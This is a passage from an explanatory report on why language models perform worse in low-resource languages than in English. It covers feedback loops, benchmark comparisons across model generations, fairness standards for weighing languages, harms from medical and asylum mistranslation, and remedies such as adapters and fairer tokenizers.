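When the groups are nearly equal, each round multiplies the difference between them by about 1.1. This growth depends on how users react to errors. If the share who stay were e^(−2 × error), the multiplier would be 0.68, and the difference would shrink until the groups were equal again. Almost everyone would leave after each round, so the groups' sizes would depend more on the equal numbers of new users than on the earlier difference.

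The example also assumes that any change that helps one group hurts the other. A language model can give different answers in English and Swahili, so improving its answers in one language needn't harm those in the other. Interference and limited capacity create some conflict, but less than in the example. Even without any conflict, a drop in Swahili use could still matter, because the developer would have fewer Swahili conversations to learn from.

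Hashimoto and colleagues propose giving more weight to examples with high error, using the same kind of limit as χ-IBR. They report that this improved satisfaction among minority users in a text autocomplete task with paid online workers. Their method doesn't require knowing which group a user belongs to. Developers of a multilingual model can usually identify the language, which makes the problem easier to detect.

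### Whether speakers switch to English

This loop can affect languages only if poor performance changes which language people use and that change affects how later models are trained. Pretraining relies heavily on web text, so the loop would probably work mainly through training after pretraining, on users' conversations and ratings. It would be weak if developers made little use of such data or collected a fixed amount in each language.

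People might also keep using a model but switch to English. A bilingual Tamil speaker who gets bad answers in Tamil may ask the next question in English. The problem wouldn't show up in the company's total user numbers, because it keeps the customer, but the company collects an English conversation instead of a Tamil one.

There are signs that technology can push people toward English. In a commentary for Fortune (2024), the head of DCKAP, a company developing a Tamil keyboard, wrote that younger Tamil speakers get used to using English first because most computers and phones are designed for it. This is an anecdote about devices rather than AI, from someone with a product to promote. According to the commentary, some people in Chennai also look down on Tamil, and that could encourage the use of English even if every device worked perfectly in Tamil.

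Global Voices' *Lost in translation* (2026) describes someone who asks for an email in Tamil and gets an error-filled draft in English. It suggests that such users may decide AI tools are more trouble than they're worth, but gives no figures on how many do. A language can also lack user data because devices don't support it. Stanford HAI's *How Can AI Support Language Digitization and Digital Inclusion?* reports that mainstream devices and software lack support for more than 6,000 of the world's roughly 7,000 living languages. If people can't type a language, they'll produce little text in it however good the models are, so this is a fixed barrier rather than a feedback loop.

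AI companies could test the loop directly by giving a random half of their Tamil-speaking users a model with better Tamil, keeping the other half on the existing model, and comparing how many stay and how often they write in Tamil. Random assignment would separate the effect of the model from social pressure to use English.

If the better model led to more Tamil conversations, the company could train a separate new model on each group's data, keeping the starting model and data selection rules the same. There would be a loop only if the new model trained on data from the group that used the better model turned out better at Tamil. If the two new models performed equally well, people's choice of language would still affect how useful AI is to them, but it wouldn't make the next model worse.

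## Whether larger and newer models close the gap

Larger models trained on more text should narrow the gap if its main causes are scarce text and limited capacity. The gap should persist or widen as models improve if feedback loops are the main cause. On knowledge exams, the best recent models have almost closed the gap for some low-resource languages, including Yoruba, but it remains large for others, such as Twi, even in strong models.

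### Why neither pattern is proof

The gap can narrow even while a feedback loop slows progress. For example, a developer may collect more Yoruba text or adopt a tokenizer that suits Yoruba better, and the gains could outweigh the loop's effect.

A lasting gap doesn't prove there is a loop either. In the scaling formula given earlier, a larger model shrinks only the term for model size, A/N^α. If the amount of text in a language doesn't grow, the term for text, B/D^β, stays the same. So if scarcity explains the gap, we should expect larger models alone to leave part of it.

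Models of different sizes in one family usually share a tokenizer and much of their training text, so comparing them mostly tests the effect of capacity. It can't reveal a feedback loop between generations. Comparing generations could, but developers tend to change the training text, tokenizer and later training all at once, and they seldom publish how much text they used in each language.

### Point gaps, error ratios and odds

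Suppose a model scores 90% in English and 60% in another language, and its successor scores 98% and 90%. The gap falls from 30 points to 8. But errors in the other language go from four times as common as in English (40% against 10%) to five times as common (10% against 2%).

A third measure, the odds ratio, divides the odds of a right answer in English by the odds in the other language. In this example it falls only slightly, from 6 (9 to 1 in English and 1.5 to 1 in the other language) to 5.4 (49 to 1 and 9 to 1).

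Point gaps also tend to be small when scores are very low or very high. A common statistical model of test scores shows why:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − d))

Here a is the model's ability relative to the difficulty of the test, and d is the language's handicap, which is 0 for English. In the table, the other language's handicap stays at 2 while ability rises.

| Ability | English score | Other language's score | Gap in points | Error ratio |
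|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 2% | 10 | 1.1 |
| 0 | 50% | 12% | 38 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 73% | 27% | 46 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 88% | 50% | 38 | 4.2 |
| 4 | 98% | 88% | 10 | 6.6 |

The handicap is the same in every row, an odds ratio of 7.4, but the point gap widens and then narrows, while the error ratio rises throughout. A better model can therefore have a wider point gap than its predecessor on a hard test and a narrower one on an easy test.

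Real scores can be just as ambiguous. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) covers tests in five African languages. One test compared GPT-3.5 Turbo with the newer GPT-4o mini on about 500 questions per language. The table gives the three measures for three of the languages, with the older model's figure first.

| | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o mini | Gap to English in points | Error ratio | Odds ratio |
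|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 80.3% | 93.9% | | | |
| Amharic | 6.1% | 42.7% | 74.2 → 51.2 | 4.8 → 9.4 | 63 → 21 |
| Hausa | 26.1% | 58.5% | 54.2 → 35.4 | 3.8 → 6.8 | 12 → 11 |
| Northern Sotho | 26.9% | 37.4% | 53.4 → 56.5 | 3.7 → 10.3 | 11 → 26 |

The gap between Amharic and English narrowed by two of the three measures and widened by the third. For Northern Sotho, the gap widened by all three, even though its score rose by more than ten points. OpenAI concluded that the full-size GPT-4o narrowed the gap between these African languages and English.

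### Larger models in the same family

In *BenchMAX*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested models on ten tasks in 17 languages, including coding, science questions, following instructions and translation. They measured the gap on each task as

GAP = Σ max(s(English) − s(l), 0) / (n − 1)

where s(l) is the score in language l, the sum covers every language except English, and n is the number of languages. If a model scores 70 in English and 74, 68, 60 and 50 in four other languages, the gaps are 0, 2, 10 and 20, and GAP is 8.

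Larger models had higher average scores on nearly every task. On maths problems, for example, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 scored 63.4% and the 70-billion-parameter version scored 79.7%. But in most model families, the larger of two models had the smaller GAP on only slightly more than half the tasks. In Google's Gemma 2 family, the 9-billion-parameter model had a smaller GAP than the 27-billion-parameter one on most tasks. Huang and colleagues conclude that increasing model size alone may not remove the disparity.

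That is weaker evidence against the capacity explanation than it seems, because some small models scored too low to have a large gap. The smaller Gemma 2 averaged 23.9% on the science questions, no better than chance. The formula also leaves out any language that beats English, so languages that score below English by chance can raise GAP, and those that score above it by chance don't offset them. One of the coding tests had only 164 problems, so chance could have a large effect on its scores.

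On most tasks, the small and large versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 were strong and weak in similar languages, with correlations above 0.7. The larger model therefore tends to be better in every language but still weak in the same ones, as one would expect if both learned from similar text.

In *PluraMath*, Hämmerl, Dementieva and colleagues (2026) tested 27 models on 500 maths problems in 18 underrepresented languages and compared the results with those in four high-resource languages. Native speakers checked the translations. On average, models scored 2.15 points lower in the underrepresented languages. The difference was 0.67 points in Greek and Polish but 4.86 in Amharic and in Chuvash, a Turkic language of Russia. Languages in higher resource tiers tended to rank higher (a correlation of 0.65).

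Small models were often erratic across languages, while larger recent ones were steadier, especially commercial models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. This fits the capacity explanation, but the commercial models may also have had better training text.

The gaps look small partly because scores were low in every language. The overall score is

(a₁ + 2a₂ + 4a₃ + 8a₄) / 15

where a₁ is accuracy on the easiest problems and a₄ on the hardest, so the hardest quarter of the problems makes up more than half the score. Models also had only 2,000 tokens for their reasoning and answer, and they often ran out before finishing. That limit could be harsher in Amharic, which takes more tokens, if the model reasons in Amharic.

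Hämmerl and colleagues also tried two methods, asking models to reason in English and translating the problems back into a high-resource language, but neither helped most models much. If the models mainly struggled to understand the questions, translation should have helped more, although machine translation may have introduced errors.

### Newer generations

Anthropic has published scores in the same 14 languages for several generations of Claude, each as a percentage of the model's English score. The table shows the scores for its mid-priced Sonnet models. The figures for the first two models come from the oldest version of Anthropic's page, those for Sonnet 4.5 from a later version, and those for Sonnet 5.5 from the current one.

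| | Sonnet 3.5 v2 (October 2024) | Sonnet 4 (May 2025) | Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | Sonnet 5.5 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 96.9% | 97.5% | 98.2% | 99.0% |
| Hindi | 89.3% | 95.8% | 96.7% | 98.5% |
| Bengali | 85.9% | 94.4% | 95.4% | 97.2% |
| Swahili | 83.9% | 87.1% | 91.1% | 96.9% |
| Yoruba | 64.9% | 76.4% | 79.7% | 93.6% |

The languages furthest behind gained the most. In Yoruba, the cheaper Haiku models improved from 46.1% in 2024 to 52.7% in October 2025 and 87.0% in 2026. Opus 5.5, another 2026 model, reaches 96.3%.

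The latest jump is hard to interpret because Anthropic changed how it tested the models. All the scores come from translated versions of MMLU, but the 2026 models were tested on a different version and at the highest reasoning effort. Progress was also uneven, as Sonnet 4 was slightly further behind in Swahili than its predecessor, Sonnet 3.7, which reached 89.2%.

The error ratio for Yoruba has almost certainly fallen too. If a model scores E in English and a fraction r of that in Yoruba, the ratio is

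(1 − rE) / (1 − E)

If Sonnet 3.5 v2 scored 90% in English, its ratio would be 4.2. Sonnet 5.5 would need to score about 98% in English to have a ratio that high, and at 94% its ratio would be 2.0. A 98% score is unlikely because, as Huang and colleagues note, MMLU's answer key has many errors.

Yoruba's progress is evidence against a feedback loop strong enough to keep every weak language behind, though a weaker loop could still exist. Anthropic doesn't publish how much Yoruba text it used, so it isn't clear whether the improvement came from more text, larger models or better training. Yoruba may also be unrepresentative, because a company that publishes a language's scores has a reason to improve them, and most low-resource languages aren't in the table.

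OpenAI's results for August 2025 show smaller changes. According to Slator's *ChatGPT5 Multilingual Performance*, the reasoning version of GPT-5 was marginally better than the earlier o3 model in eight languages, including Swahili, Yoruba and Bengali, and slightly worse in Arabic, French, German, Italian and Spanish. The faster version of GPT-5 was marginally weaker than o3 in all 13 languages. These small differences are hard to interpret because strong models already score close to the maximum on this test.

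*Bluesky Thread* (Kellogg, 2025) lists average scores from November 2025 for two Google models. Gemini 3 Pro scored 91.8% on multilingual MMLU, up from 89.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 93.4% on a common-sense test in more than 100 languages, up from 91.5%. Both averages could have risen without any improvement in the weakest languages.

Chen and Jumelet's grammar scores differ by how much web text a language has. The table compares the largest models from successive generations, before any training to follow instructions.

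| | Gemma 3 → Gemma 4 | Qwen 3 → Qwen 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Most text (7 languages) | 98.6% → 98.9% | 97.0% → 97.9% |
| A fair amount (38 languages) | 96.8% → 97.8% | 93.2% → 95.6% |
| Little (20 languages) | 86.6% → 88.2% | 81.1% → 86.4% |
| Least or none (36 languages) | 66.7% → 68.6% | 63.3% → 66.3% |

The gap between the top and bottom groups shrank by about two points in each family, while the error ratio rose from 24 to 28 for Gemma and from 12 to 16 for Qwen. Qwen's gain in languages with little text was the largest. Scores in languages with almost no text improved less and stayed much closer to chance. This fits the scarcity explanation, in which better training needs at least some text.

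### When English isn't the best language

Explanations based on the amount of text usually imply that models should be best in English. *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages* (Moskvina, Montero and colleagues, 2026) reports an exception. The study tested three models in 12 languages, along with 40 native speakers of each language, using short scenarios followed by a yes-or-no question. In one scenario, John deceives Mary, Lucy "was deceived by Mary", and the question is whether Mary deceived Lucy.

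| | People | GPT-4o | Grok-3 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 95% | 94% | 92% | 91% |
| Italian | 94% | 89% | 91% | 93% |
| Catalan | 94% | 92% | 87% | 77% |
| English | 94% | 82% | 91% | 75% |
| Greek | 94% | 72% | 66% | 63% |
| Japanese | 98% | 59% | 59% | 51% |

English was GPT-4o's sixth-best language and DeepSeek-V3's eighth-best. For Grok-3, it was statistically tied with the best languages. GPT-4o scored ten points higher in Catalan than in English, although Catalan has only about four million native speakers. The models did little better than guessing in Japanese, even though a great deal of Japanese text exists. Native speakers answered 98% of the Japanese questions correctly, so the questions can't simply have been confusing.

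In all three models, Moskvina and colleagues found that accuracy was higher in languages closer to Spanish, while closeness to English mattered less or went with lower accuracy. One possible reason is cross-lingual transfer, in which training on Spanish, Italian or Catalan also improves accuracy in the other two. But these are three of only 12 languages in the study, so the result could reflect something else that Romance languages share, such as how they express who did what to whom.

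The test covers one narrow skill, and the models date from 2024 and early 2025. Its results are still hard to explain by a scarcity of text alone, or by any feedback loop that always favours the language with the most text. Moskvina and colleagues also cite a study of 26 languages in which models did better in Romance languages, Polish and Russian than in English at finding information in long documents.

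### Languages that remain far behind

*AfroBench* (2023), later extended to include models from 2025, combines 22 datasets covering 15 tasks and 64 African languages. It finds a large gap between these languages and English. The gap is smaller for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro than for open models, but all the general models did worse than systems trained specifically for the tasks. These results predate the newest Claude and GPT models, so they may understate what the best models can now do.

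More recent results vary greatly between African languages. GPT-5, for example, solved almost twice as many of Xu and colleagues' maths problems in Swahili as in Twi, a difference that an average for "African languages" would hide.

*MultiWikiQA* (2025) extends testing to more than 300 languages with questions about Wikipedia articles. The Mistral and Llama models it covers scored between 70% and 78% in Afrikaans, but only 15% to 25% in Amis, an indigenous language of Taiwan. They also scored about 20% in Amharic, which has roughly 32 million native speakers. However, the Amharic result may reflect a problem with the questions or the scoring, because XLM-R, a much older and weaker model, scored almost the same, at 21%.

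### Knowledge exams and open writing

Exams barely measure writing, but translation offers some evidence on whether larger models write better. In *BenchMAX*, Qwen 2.5's score for translating from English into the other languages rose from 16.6 with 7 billion parameters to 25.8 with 72 billion. Its score for translating into English rose from 25.6 to 33.3. The much larger DeepSeek-V3 scored nearly the same in both directions, with 33.9 from English and 34.5 into English. The scores use a version of BLEU, which isn't strictly comparable between target languages, and the averages include widely used languages such as French and Chinese.

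Training a model for harder reasoning can make it worse at translating from English. Huang and colleagues compared Llama 3.3 70B with a version trained on the output of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. The second version's average score on programming problems was higher, at 54.8% compared with 34.7%, but its score for translating from English was lower, at 26.0 compared with 31.5. Models trained this way often mixed languages in their translations.

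Training to follow instructions can also affect skills differently. In Chen and Jumelet's grammar tests, Gemma 4 gave the correct sentence a higher probability 85.6% of the time before this training and 76.1% after it, averaged over all 101 languages. The later score is slightly below Gemma 3's 79.5%. But when they asked the trained models directly which sentence was correct, Gemma 4 did better than Gemma 3, scoring 82.3% compared with 74.0%.

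Hämmerl and colleagues had people read a sample of the models' maths reasoning. In the underrepresented languages, the reasoning was less coherent and less often in the language of the question. All the models they examined except Gemma frequently switched to English. These problems would not show up in a score based only on final answers, but they would affect a student who needs an explanation in Tatar.

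## What fairness between languages requires

If one model is at least as good as another in every language and better in some, the choice between them is easy. More often, each model is better in some languages, so developers need a standard for weighing one language against another. Choudhury and Deshpande (2021), in *How Linguistically Fair Are Multilingual Pre-Trained Language Models?*, found that researchers choosing between such models usually compared average scores and didn't explain why.

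### One choice under different standards

Suppose model A scores 90, 80 and 40 in three languages, and model B scores 75, 70 and 62.

| Standard | Model A | Model B | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average | 70 | 69 | A |
| Best result for the worst-served language | 40 | 62 | B |
| Equality (Gini coefficient, lower is more equal) | 0.16 | 0.04 | B |
| Average weighted by speakers: English, Hindi, Telugu | 85.1 | 73.1 | A |
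| Average weighted by speakers: Czech, Ukrainian, Hindi | 43.3 | 62.7 | B |

The last two rows assign the invented scores to real languages, in the order shown. The speaker numbers come from Gupta, Pal Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), *Multilingual Performance Biases of Large Language Models in Education*: 1.5 billion for English, 609 million for Hindi, 96 million for Telugu, 39 million for Ukrainian and 12 million for Czech. When the worst-served language is Telugu, which has the fewest speakers of the three in its row, counting speakers increases A's lead from one point to 12. When it is Hindi, which has the most speakers of the three in its row, B leads by 19 points.

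### Reasons for and against each standard

The plain average gives a point the same value in every language, so maximising it gives the most total performance. But high scores in some languages can hide a failure in another. Choudhury and Deshpande give a real case in which models labelled words as nouns, verbs and so on. XLM-R narrowly beat a Google model called MMTE on average, by 72.6 to 72.3, but XLM-R scored only 15.9 in its worst language, while MMTE scored 43.1.

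Choudhury and Deshpande favour choosing the model with the highest minimum score, an idea they take from the philosopher John Rawls, who gave priority to the worst off. This is also the cautious choice when nobody knows how much people will use each language. If everyone used the third language, model A would score 40 and model B 62.

The rule also follows from more basic conditions. The first three are that a model that is better in every language should win, that all languages should count alike, and that rescaling every score in the same way shouldn't change the choice. The fourth is that if two models differ in only two languages, and one model's scores in those languages both lie between the other's, the model with the narrower gap should win. With a technical assumption about which models are available, these conditions imply that the best model must have the highest minimum score.

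The argument for the rule depends mostly on the condition about gaps, which leads to the same drawback as group DRO because it ranks scores of 41 and 42 above scores of 40 and 90. Anyone who thinks a 48-point loss for one language outweighs a one-point gain for another will reject that condition and needn't accept the rule. A single faulty test can also decide the outcome, so Choudhury and Deshpande advise checking unusually low scores before applying the rule.

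In *Evaluating the Diversity, Equity and Inclusion of NLP Technology*, Khanuja, Ruder and Talukdar (2022) argue for measuring equality directly with the Gini coefficient. They say technology shouldn't discriminate against speakers of any language, and that raising the average may only make the "rich richer". The main objection is that a model equally bad in every language would score as perfectly equal.

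Their evidence is also less clear than it looks. They compared models on 22 Indian languages and English, and the Gini coefficient stayed at about 0.76 even for the best models. But most of the languages had no test data for most tasks. The sentence-judging task had tests in only three of the 23 languages, and its coefficient was 0.87 or 0.88. Three equal scores and 20 zeros would give 0.87, so the figure mostly reflects missing tests and could hardly have fallen however much the models improved in the three tested languages.

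Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021), in *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, combine two standards in one formula:

M = Σ d_l u_l, where d_l = n_l^τ / Σ n_j^τ

Here u_l is performance in language l as a share of the best possible, n_l is its number of speakers and d_l is its weight. Every speaker counts equally when τ is 1, and every language counts equally when τ is 0. In the example with English, Hindi and Telugu, Telugu's weight rises from 4% at τ = 1 to 13% at τ = 0.5 and 33% at τ = 0.

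The choice of τ changes which languages a developer should improve first. Blasi and colleagues found that counting speakers favours Mandarin, Hindi and Spanish, which already have fairly good technology. A balance between counting speakers and counting languages favours languages such as Amharic, Bengali and Yoruba, which have many speakers but poor technology. Moving further towards counting languages favours small ones such as North Sami and Warlpiri.

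Weighting each language by its number of speakers treats people equally but gives small languages almost no weight. It can also count bilingual people twice, even those happy to use only one of their languages. Weighting all languages equally protects small ones, but then a language with a hundred speakers matters as much as Hindi. The result also depends on how linguists distinguish languages from dialects, because splitting one language into two doubles its weight.

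These standards don't depend on why a language is behind. Choudhury and Deshpande describe another view that separates luck from work. Dutch benefits more than Japanese from English training text because it happens to resemble English, which is luck. Work is the effort and money people put into creating data. On this view, a gap is acceptable if it comes from differences in work but not if it comes from luck.

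Speakers often have little control over how much work goes into their language. Blasi and colleagues found that the economic output of a language's users predicted the number of research papers about it better than the number of users did. Papers that covered more languages received no more citations, so researchers had little career incentive to cover more. Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha (2025) interviewed 22 AI experts working on four low-resource languages for *Think Outside the Data*, and found that social and political factors, as well as scarce data, held back moderation tools.

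### What should be equal

A test score only approximates how much a model helps someone. A model can be equally accurate in two languages while speakers of one pay more because their text takes more tokens. A model may also be too large to run on people's devices, so Khanuja and colleagues measure memory use and speed on an ordinary processor as well as accuracy.

Usefulness doesn't always rise steadily with scores either. If a translation needs a score of 60 to be usable, model A works in two of its three languages and model B works in all three. If it needs 80, A still works in two but B works in none. Speakers may also want something the test doesn't measure. Choudhury and Deshpande point out that a predictive keyboard or speech recognition might be more useful to some communities than a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another.

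Safety needs separate attention because training models to refuse dangerous requests is often weaker outside English, according to research cited in *Safety That Does Not Transfer* (Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues, 2026). In medicine, safety also requires correct answers, such as when someone asks for help with a sick child.

### Harms to users

Medical translation provides some of the clearest evidence of how unequal quality could hurt people. *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025) compared Microsoft's translation system with professional translators on 34 sets of discharge instructions from a Seattle children's hospital, divided into 148 sections. Other translators graded the results without knowing which were machine translations. The table shows the share of sections with an error serious enough to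 delay or impair care, or harm the patient.

| | AI translation | Professional translation |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% |
| Chinese | 52% | 20% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% |

One error replaced "changes in sensation" with "changes in poetry" in a warning about what to expect after surgery. The graders judged the likely effect of each error, so the study doesn't show that any patient came to harm. Chinese did badly despite having plenty of text, so a shortage of text can't be the only cause.

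The system was also a dedicated translator rather than a chatbot. *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* found that ChatGPT-4 produced no harmful translations into Albanian, Portuguese or Vietnamese, while Google Translate and Microsoft Copilot each produced some potentially harmful ones.

Gabriel and colleagues tested medical advice in Hausa, a language with tens of millions of speakers in northern Nigeria and the Sahel. They wrote 12 questions about malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis, and asked each in English and Hausa. One question was whether a tuberculosis patient who felt well after two months could stop treatment, which normally lasts six months. Two Hausa speakers scored the answers against Nigerian guidelines, from 2 for correct to −1 for harmful.

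Five small models that can run without an internet connection had average scores of 1.57 in English and −0.03 in Hausa. Extra medical training didn't help two of them in Hausa. A much stronger Gemini model scored 2.00 in English and 1.75 in Hausa, but service errors left gaps in its results. If each small model accounts for 24 scored responses, only eight came from Gemini. The raters also disagreed about which answers were harmful. By the first count, 38% of the small models' answers in Hausa were harmful, compared with 5% in English. The Hausa figure fell to 25% after Gabriel and colleagues settled on a stricter definition of harm.

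The results suggest that a strong model can work fairly well for Hausa speakers, but that doesn't help people who can only run a small one. A fairness standard based only on the best model wouldn't account for them.

Gupta and colleagues tested six models on finding a pupil's mistake, choosing suitable feedback and tutoring. Scores averaged 70.9% in English, 63.1% in Hindi and 49.7% in Telugu. Command-A and Mistral accounted for much of the low Telugu average, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored much closer to their English results. Another model simulated the pupil in the tutoring test, and the non-English questions were machine translations, so the gap may not match what real pupils would experience.

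Errors can also affect people's dealings with public services. Respond Crisis Translation's *Lost in AI mistranslation* describes 655 evaluations of answers to questions that refugees might ask, in Arabic, Farsi, Pashto and Sorani Kurdish. In one scenario, someone with chest pain, night sweats and weight loss couldn't see a doctor because they were undocumented. Gemini sometimes declined to list herbal remedies and urged the person to get medical care in English, but never in Arabic, Pashto or Kurdish. The organisation provides human translation, so it has an interest in the result, but the evaluations show a difference in safety that a test of grammar or general knowledge would miss.

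Some asylum cases involve real-world harm from machine translation errors. A translator told PBS that a machine had changed "I" to "we" in an Afghan asylum seeker's Dari testimony, making it inconsistent with an earlier interview. The Lowy Institute describes a reported case with the same error in which an Afghan woman lost her claim. It isn't clear how common such cases are, and according to a news report in the AI Incident Database, it is hard to tell how widely the US immigration system uses machine translation.

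*Content Moderation in the Global South* (Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur, 2025) reports a survey of 562 frequent social media users in regions where people speak Maghrebi Arabic, Swahili, Tamil and Quechua. About 41% said a platform had removed or restricted their content, from 22% in the Swahili group to 58% in the Tamil group. The survey had no English comparison and relied on users' own reports. Political pressure and human moderators' mistakes could also explain many of the removals, so the figures don't measure harm from language models alone.

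### Inequality within a language

A good average in a language can hide poor results for some of its speakers. Cabello Piqueras and Søgaard (2022), in *Are Pretrained Multilingual Models Equally Fair Across Languages?*, tested for this in the early models mBERT, XLM-R and mT5. They removed one word from each of 100 sentences in English, Spanish, German and French, then asked 240 people to fill the gaps. The table shows how often XLM-R's first guess matched the answers of people in each group.

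| | English | Spanish | German | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native-speaking men | 16.7% | 13.3% | 20.7% | 16.7% |
| Native-speaking women | 16.0% | 15.3% | 24.0% | 17.3% |
| Non-native men | 15.3% | 13.5% | 15.0% | 11.4% |
| Non-native women | 20.0% | 14.7% | 13.1% | 12.7% |

XLM-R matched native speakers of German much better than non-native speakers, but in Spanish it matched the groups about equally well. A model can therefore treat groups more evenly in one language than in another. Each group gave only about 150 answers per language, so chance may explain some of the smaller differences. The test also measures whether a model chooses the same words as a group, not how well it serves that group. All four languages tested are European and well resourced.

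Ramesh, Sitaram and Choudhury found in *Fairness in Language Models Beyond English* (2023) that most research on bias between groups had focused on English. They argue that researchers can't build a separate fairness dataset for every language and culture.

Dialects raise the same problem. Khanuja and colleagues note that Hindi alone has 58 dialects, and that differences by caste, gender and religion also matter. Blasi and colleagues found that question-answering systems performed about 10% worse for speakers of coastal Swahili in Tanzania than for Swahili speakers in Kenya. Systems also did worse in regional varieties of Arabic than in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety. A developer who improves only the standard variety could raise a language's score while widening the gap between its speakers.

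Human moderators make similar mistakes. Elswah and colleagues found that companies often had moderators from one country review posts from a whole region, including posts in dialects they didn't know. If these moderators' decisions become training data, a model could learn to treat harmless dialect words as abuse.

### Communities that may not want a model

Some communities may not want outsiders to collect or model their language, even where the standards above would call for raising a low score. They may regard some texts as private or sacred, or object to a company profiting from material they created. They may also value being hard to monitor. Elswah and colleagues found that some users posted in Quechua instead of Spanish because platforms often left Quechua posts unmoderated.

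Being left out can also harm people. The World Bank notes that AI may be least useful where it could help most, in places where information is hardest to get. Unmoderated spaces can expose people to abuse, and in the survey by Elswah and colleagues, about 77% of the Quechua group worried about hate speech. A refusal on behalf of a whole community would affect members who want better translation or medical information in their own language.

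One response is to give communities more control over how others use their language. Stanford HAI recommends that communities help create AI resources and even co-own them, with ownership rules that protect the rights of the people who supply the data. This leaves open who can speak for a language spread across several countries. But it lets a developer distinguish a language that is clearly neglected, because nobody invested in it, from one that is missing because its speakers refused.

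### When a gap reinforces itself

Feedback loops would make the gap harder to justify, because a small initial difference could become a lasting one that nobody chose. In the retraining example by Hashimoto and colleagues, the difference between two groups of users grew by about a tenth each round. At that rate, a difference grows almost tenfold in 24 rounds. By then it reflects little of the effort either group's speakers put into their language, so the argument that unequal work justifies unequal results no longer applies.

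A feedback loop would also change the choice between models A and B, since the comparison covers only their current scores. If a score of 40 drives speakers away and leaves the next model with less of their text, the harm from choosing A includes those later losses. Choudhury and Deshpande defend the worst-language rule partly by assuming that resources will grow for every language, which should make results more equal over time. A feedback loop could prevent that growth for the weakest languages.

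This argument applies only if the developer's system has a feedback loop, and direct evidence from large language models is scarce. But developers who can measure a growing gap and know that their own sampling or data collection is causing it can no longer call the gap an accident if they leave the system unchanged.

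## Which remedies work, and what they cost

Each remedy for the gap between languages addresses a particular cause, so it can work and still leave a model much weaker in some languages than in others. For example, a fairer tokenizer can reduce what a Tamil speaker pays to use a model, but it doesn't give the model any more Tamil to learn from.

### Separate capacity for each language

Languages interfere with each other because they share parameters. An adapter reduces the interference by giving each language a few parameters of its own. If h is the output of one of the model's layers, a list of d numbers, the adapter changes it to

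h + U f(D h)

where D compresses h to r numbers, f is a simple non-linear function, and U expands the result back to d numbers. Developers freeze the shared model and train only D and U, on text in one language. Each layer needs 2dr extra parameters. In a model with 32 layers, with d at 4,096 and r at 64, that comes to about 17 million per language, or 1.7 billion for 100 languages. Only one language's adapter runs at a time, so answers take little longer to generate.

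Mixture-of-experts models add capacity by giving their layers many alternative blocks, called experts, and sending each token through only a few of them. This keeps the computation per token low, but the whole model still has to fit in memory. Neither adapters nor experts add training text, and neither helps when the tokenizer splits a language's words badly.

A regional model divides its capacity among fewer languages. Sarvam-30B, for example, needs far fewer tokens for Odia than GPT-4o does, but it scored well below the similarly sized Aya-Expanse-32B on the understanding tests in *DEPART*. Those tests include many languages from outside India, which puts a regional model at a disadvantage.

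### Small models for single languages

Chang, Arnett and colleagues (2024), in *Goldfish*, trained models for 350 languages, each on a single language. The largest models have 125 million parameters. Each model has its own tokenizer and learned from at most the equivalent of a gigabyte of English text, going through it ten times during training. Training all 1,154 models took less than 1/1,900 of the computation that OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020.

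The researchers compared these models with larger multilingual models by showing each model the first half of a sentence and measuring how well it predicted the second half. The table gives average perplexity, where lower is better. The bigram model is a simple baseline that predicts each token only from the one before it.

| Text used for the Goldfish model | Languages | Goldfish | Bigram model | XGLM (4.5 billion parameters) | MaLA-500 (10 billion parameters) |
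|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GB | 73 | 76.9 | 112.3 | 78.6 | 84.7 |
| 100 MB | 22 | 102.7 | 132.6 | 143.9 | 121.7 |
| 5 or 10 MB | 5 | 130.5 | 148.3 | 183.1 | 135.0 |

Goldfish beat XGLM narrowly in the languages with the most text and easily in the others. XGLM even lost to the bigram model in 24 of 102 languages. One likely reason is its training mixture, which had over 7,000 times as much Norwegian as Quechua, although Quechua has more native speakers. A larger version of XGLM, which covers only 30 fairly well-resourced languages, beat Goldfish in 28 of them. Small single-language models therefore seem most useful for languages that are underrepresented in multilingual training data.

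The Goldfish models also did well on grammar, choosing the correct sentence 78.8% of the time across 74 languages. The best multilingual model in the comparison, the one-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, scored 78.0%. But the comparison included no model above 1.7 billion parameters, so it provides little evidence about today's best models.

Goldfish scored 28.2% on reading comprehension, a test of reasoning where guessing gives 25%. The best of the small multilingual models scored only 29.0%. The English Goldfish model trained on 100 megabytes of text continued the words "Goldfish are" with "a great way to get your fish in the wild". A model like this could help with spelling or predictive typing, but it couldn't give reliable medical advice.

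### Adapting a model or starting afresh

A developer who wants a larger model for one language can train it from scratch or continue training an existing multilingual model on that language. Longpre and colleagues compared the two approaches in eight languages, using two-billion-parameter models. The adapted model was better at first, but the model trained from scratch overtook it after 144 billion to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. As a rule of thumb, they recommend adapting a multilingual model for training runs under 144 billion tokens and training from scratch for runs over 283 billion.

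They don't explain why the crossover differs between languages, and it would probably move with a better or worse starting model. For low-resource languages, though, starting from an existing model is usually the clear choice. MADLAD-400 has 770 million tokens of Swahili, so reaching 144 billion would mean training on the same text 187 times.

This is compatible with the *Goldfish* results. Those models started from scratch with only about 200 million tokens of text and still beat multilingual ones, but Chang and colleagues tested the multilingual models as released, without extra training in each language. An adapted model might have beaten both.

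### Fairer tokenizers

An ordinary tokenizer joins whichever pair of tokens is most frequent in its whole training sample, which favours the languages with the most text. Foroutan, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding*, changed this rule:

1. Count the tokens that each language needs for the same set of translated sentences.
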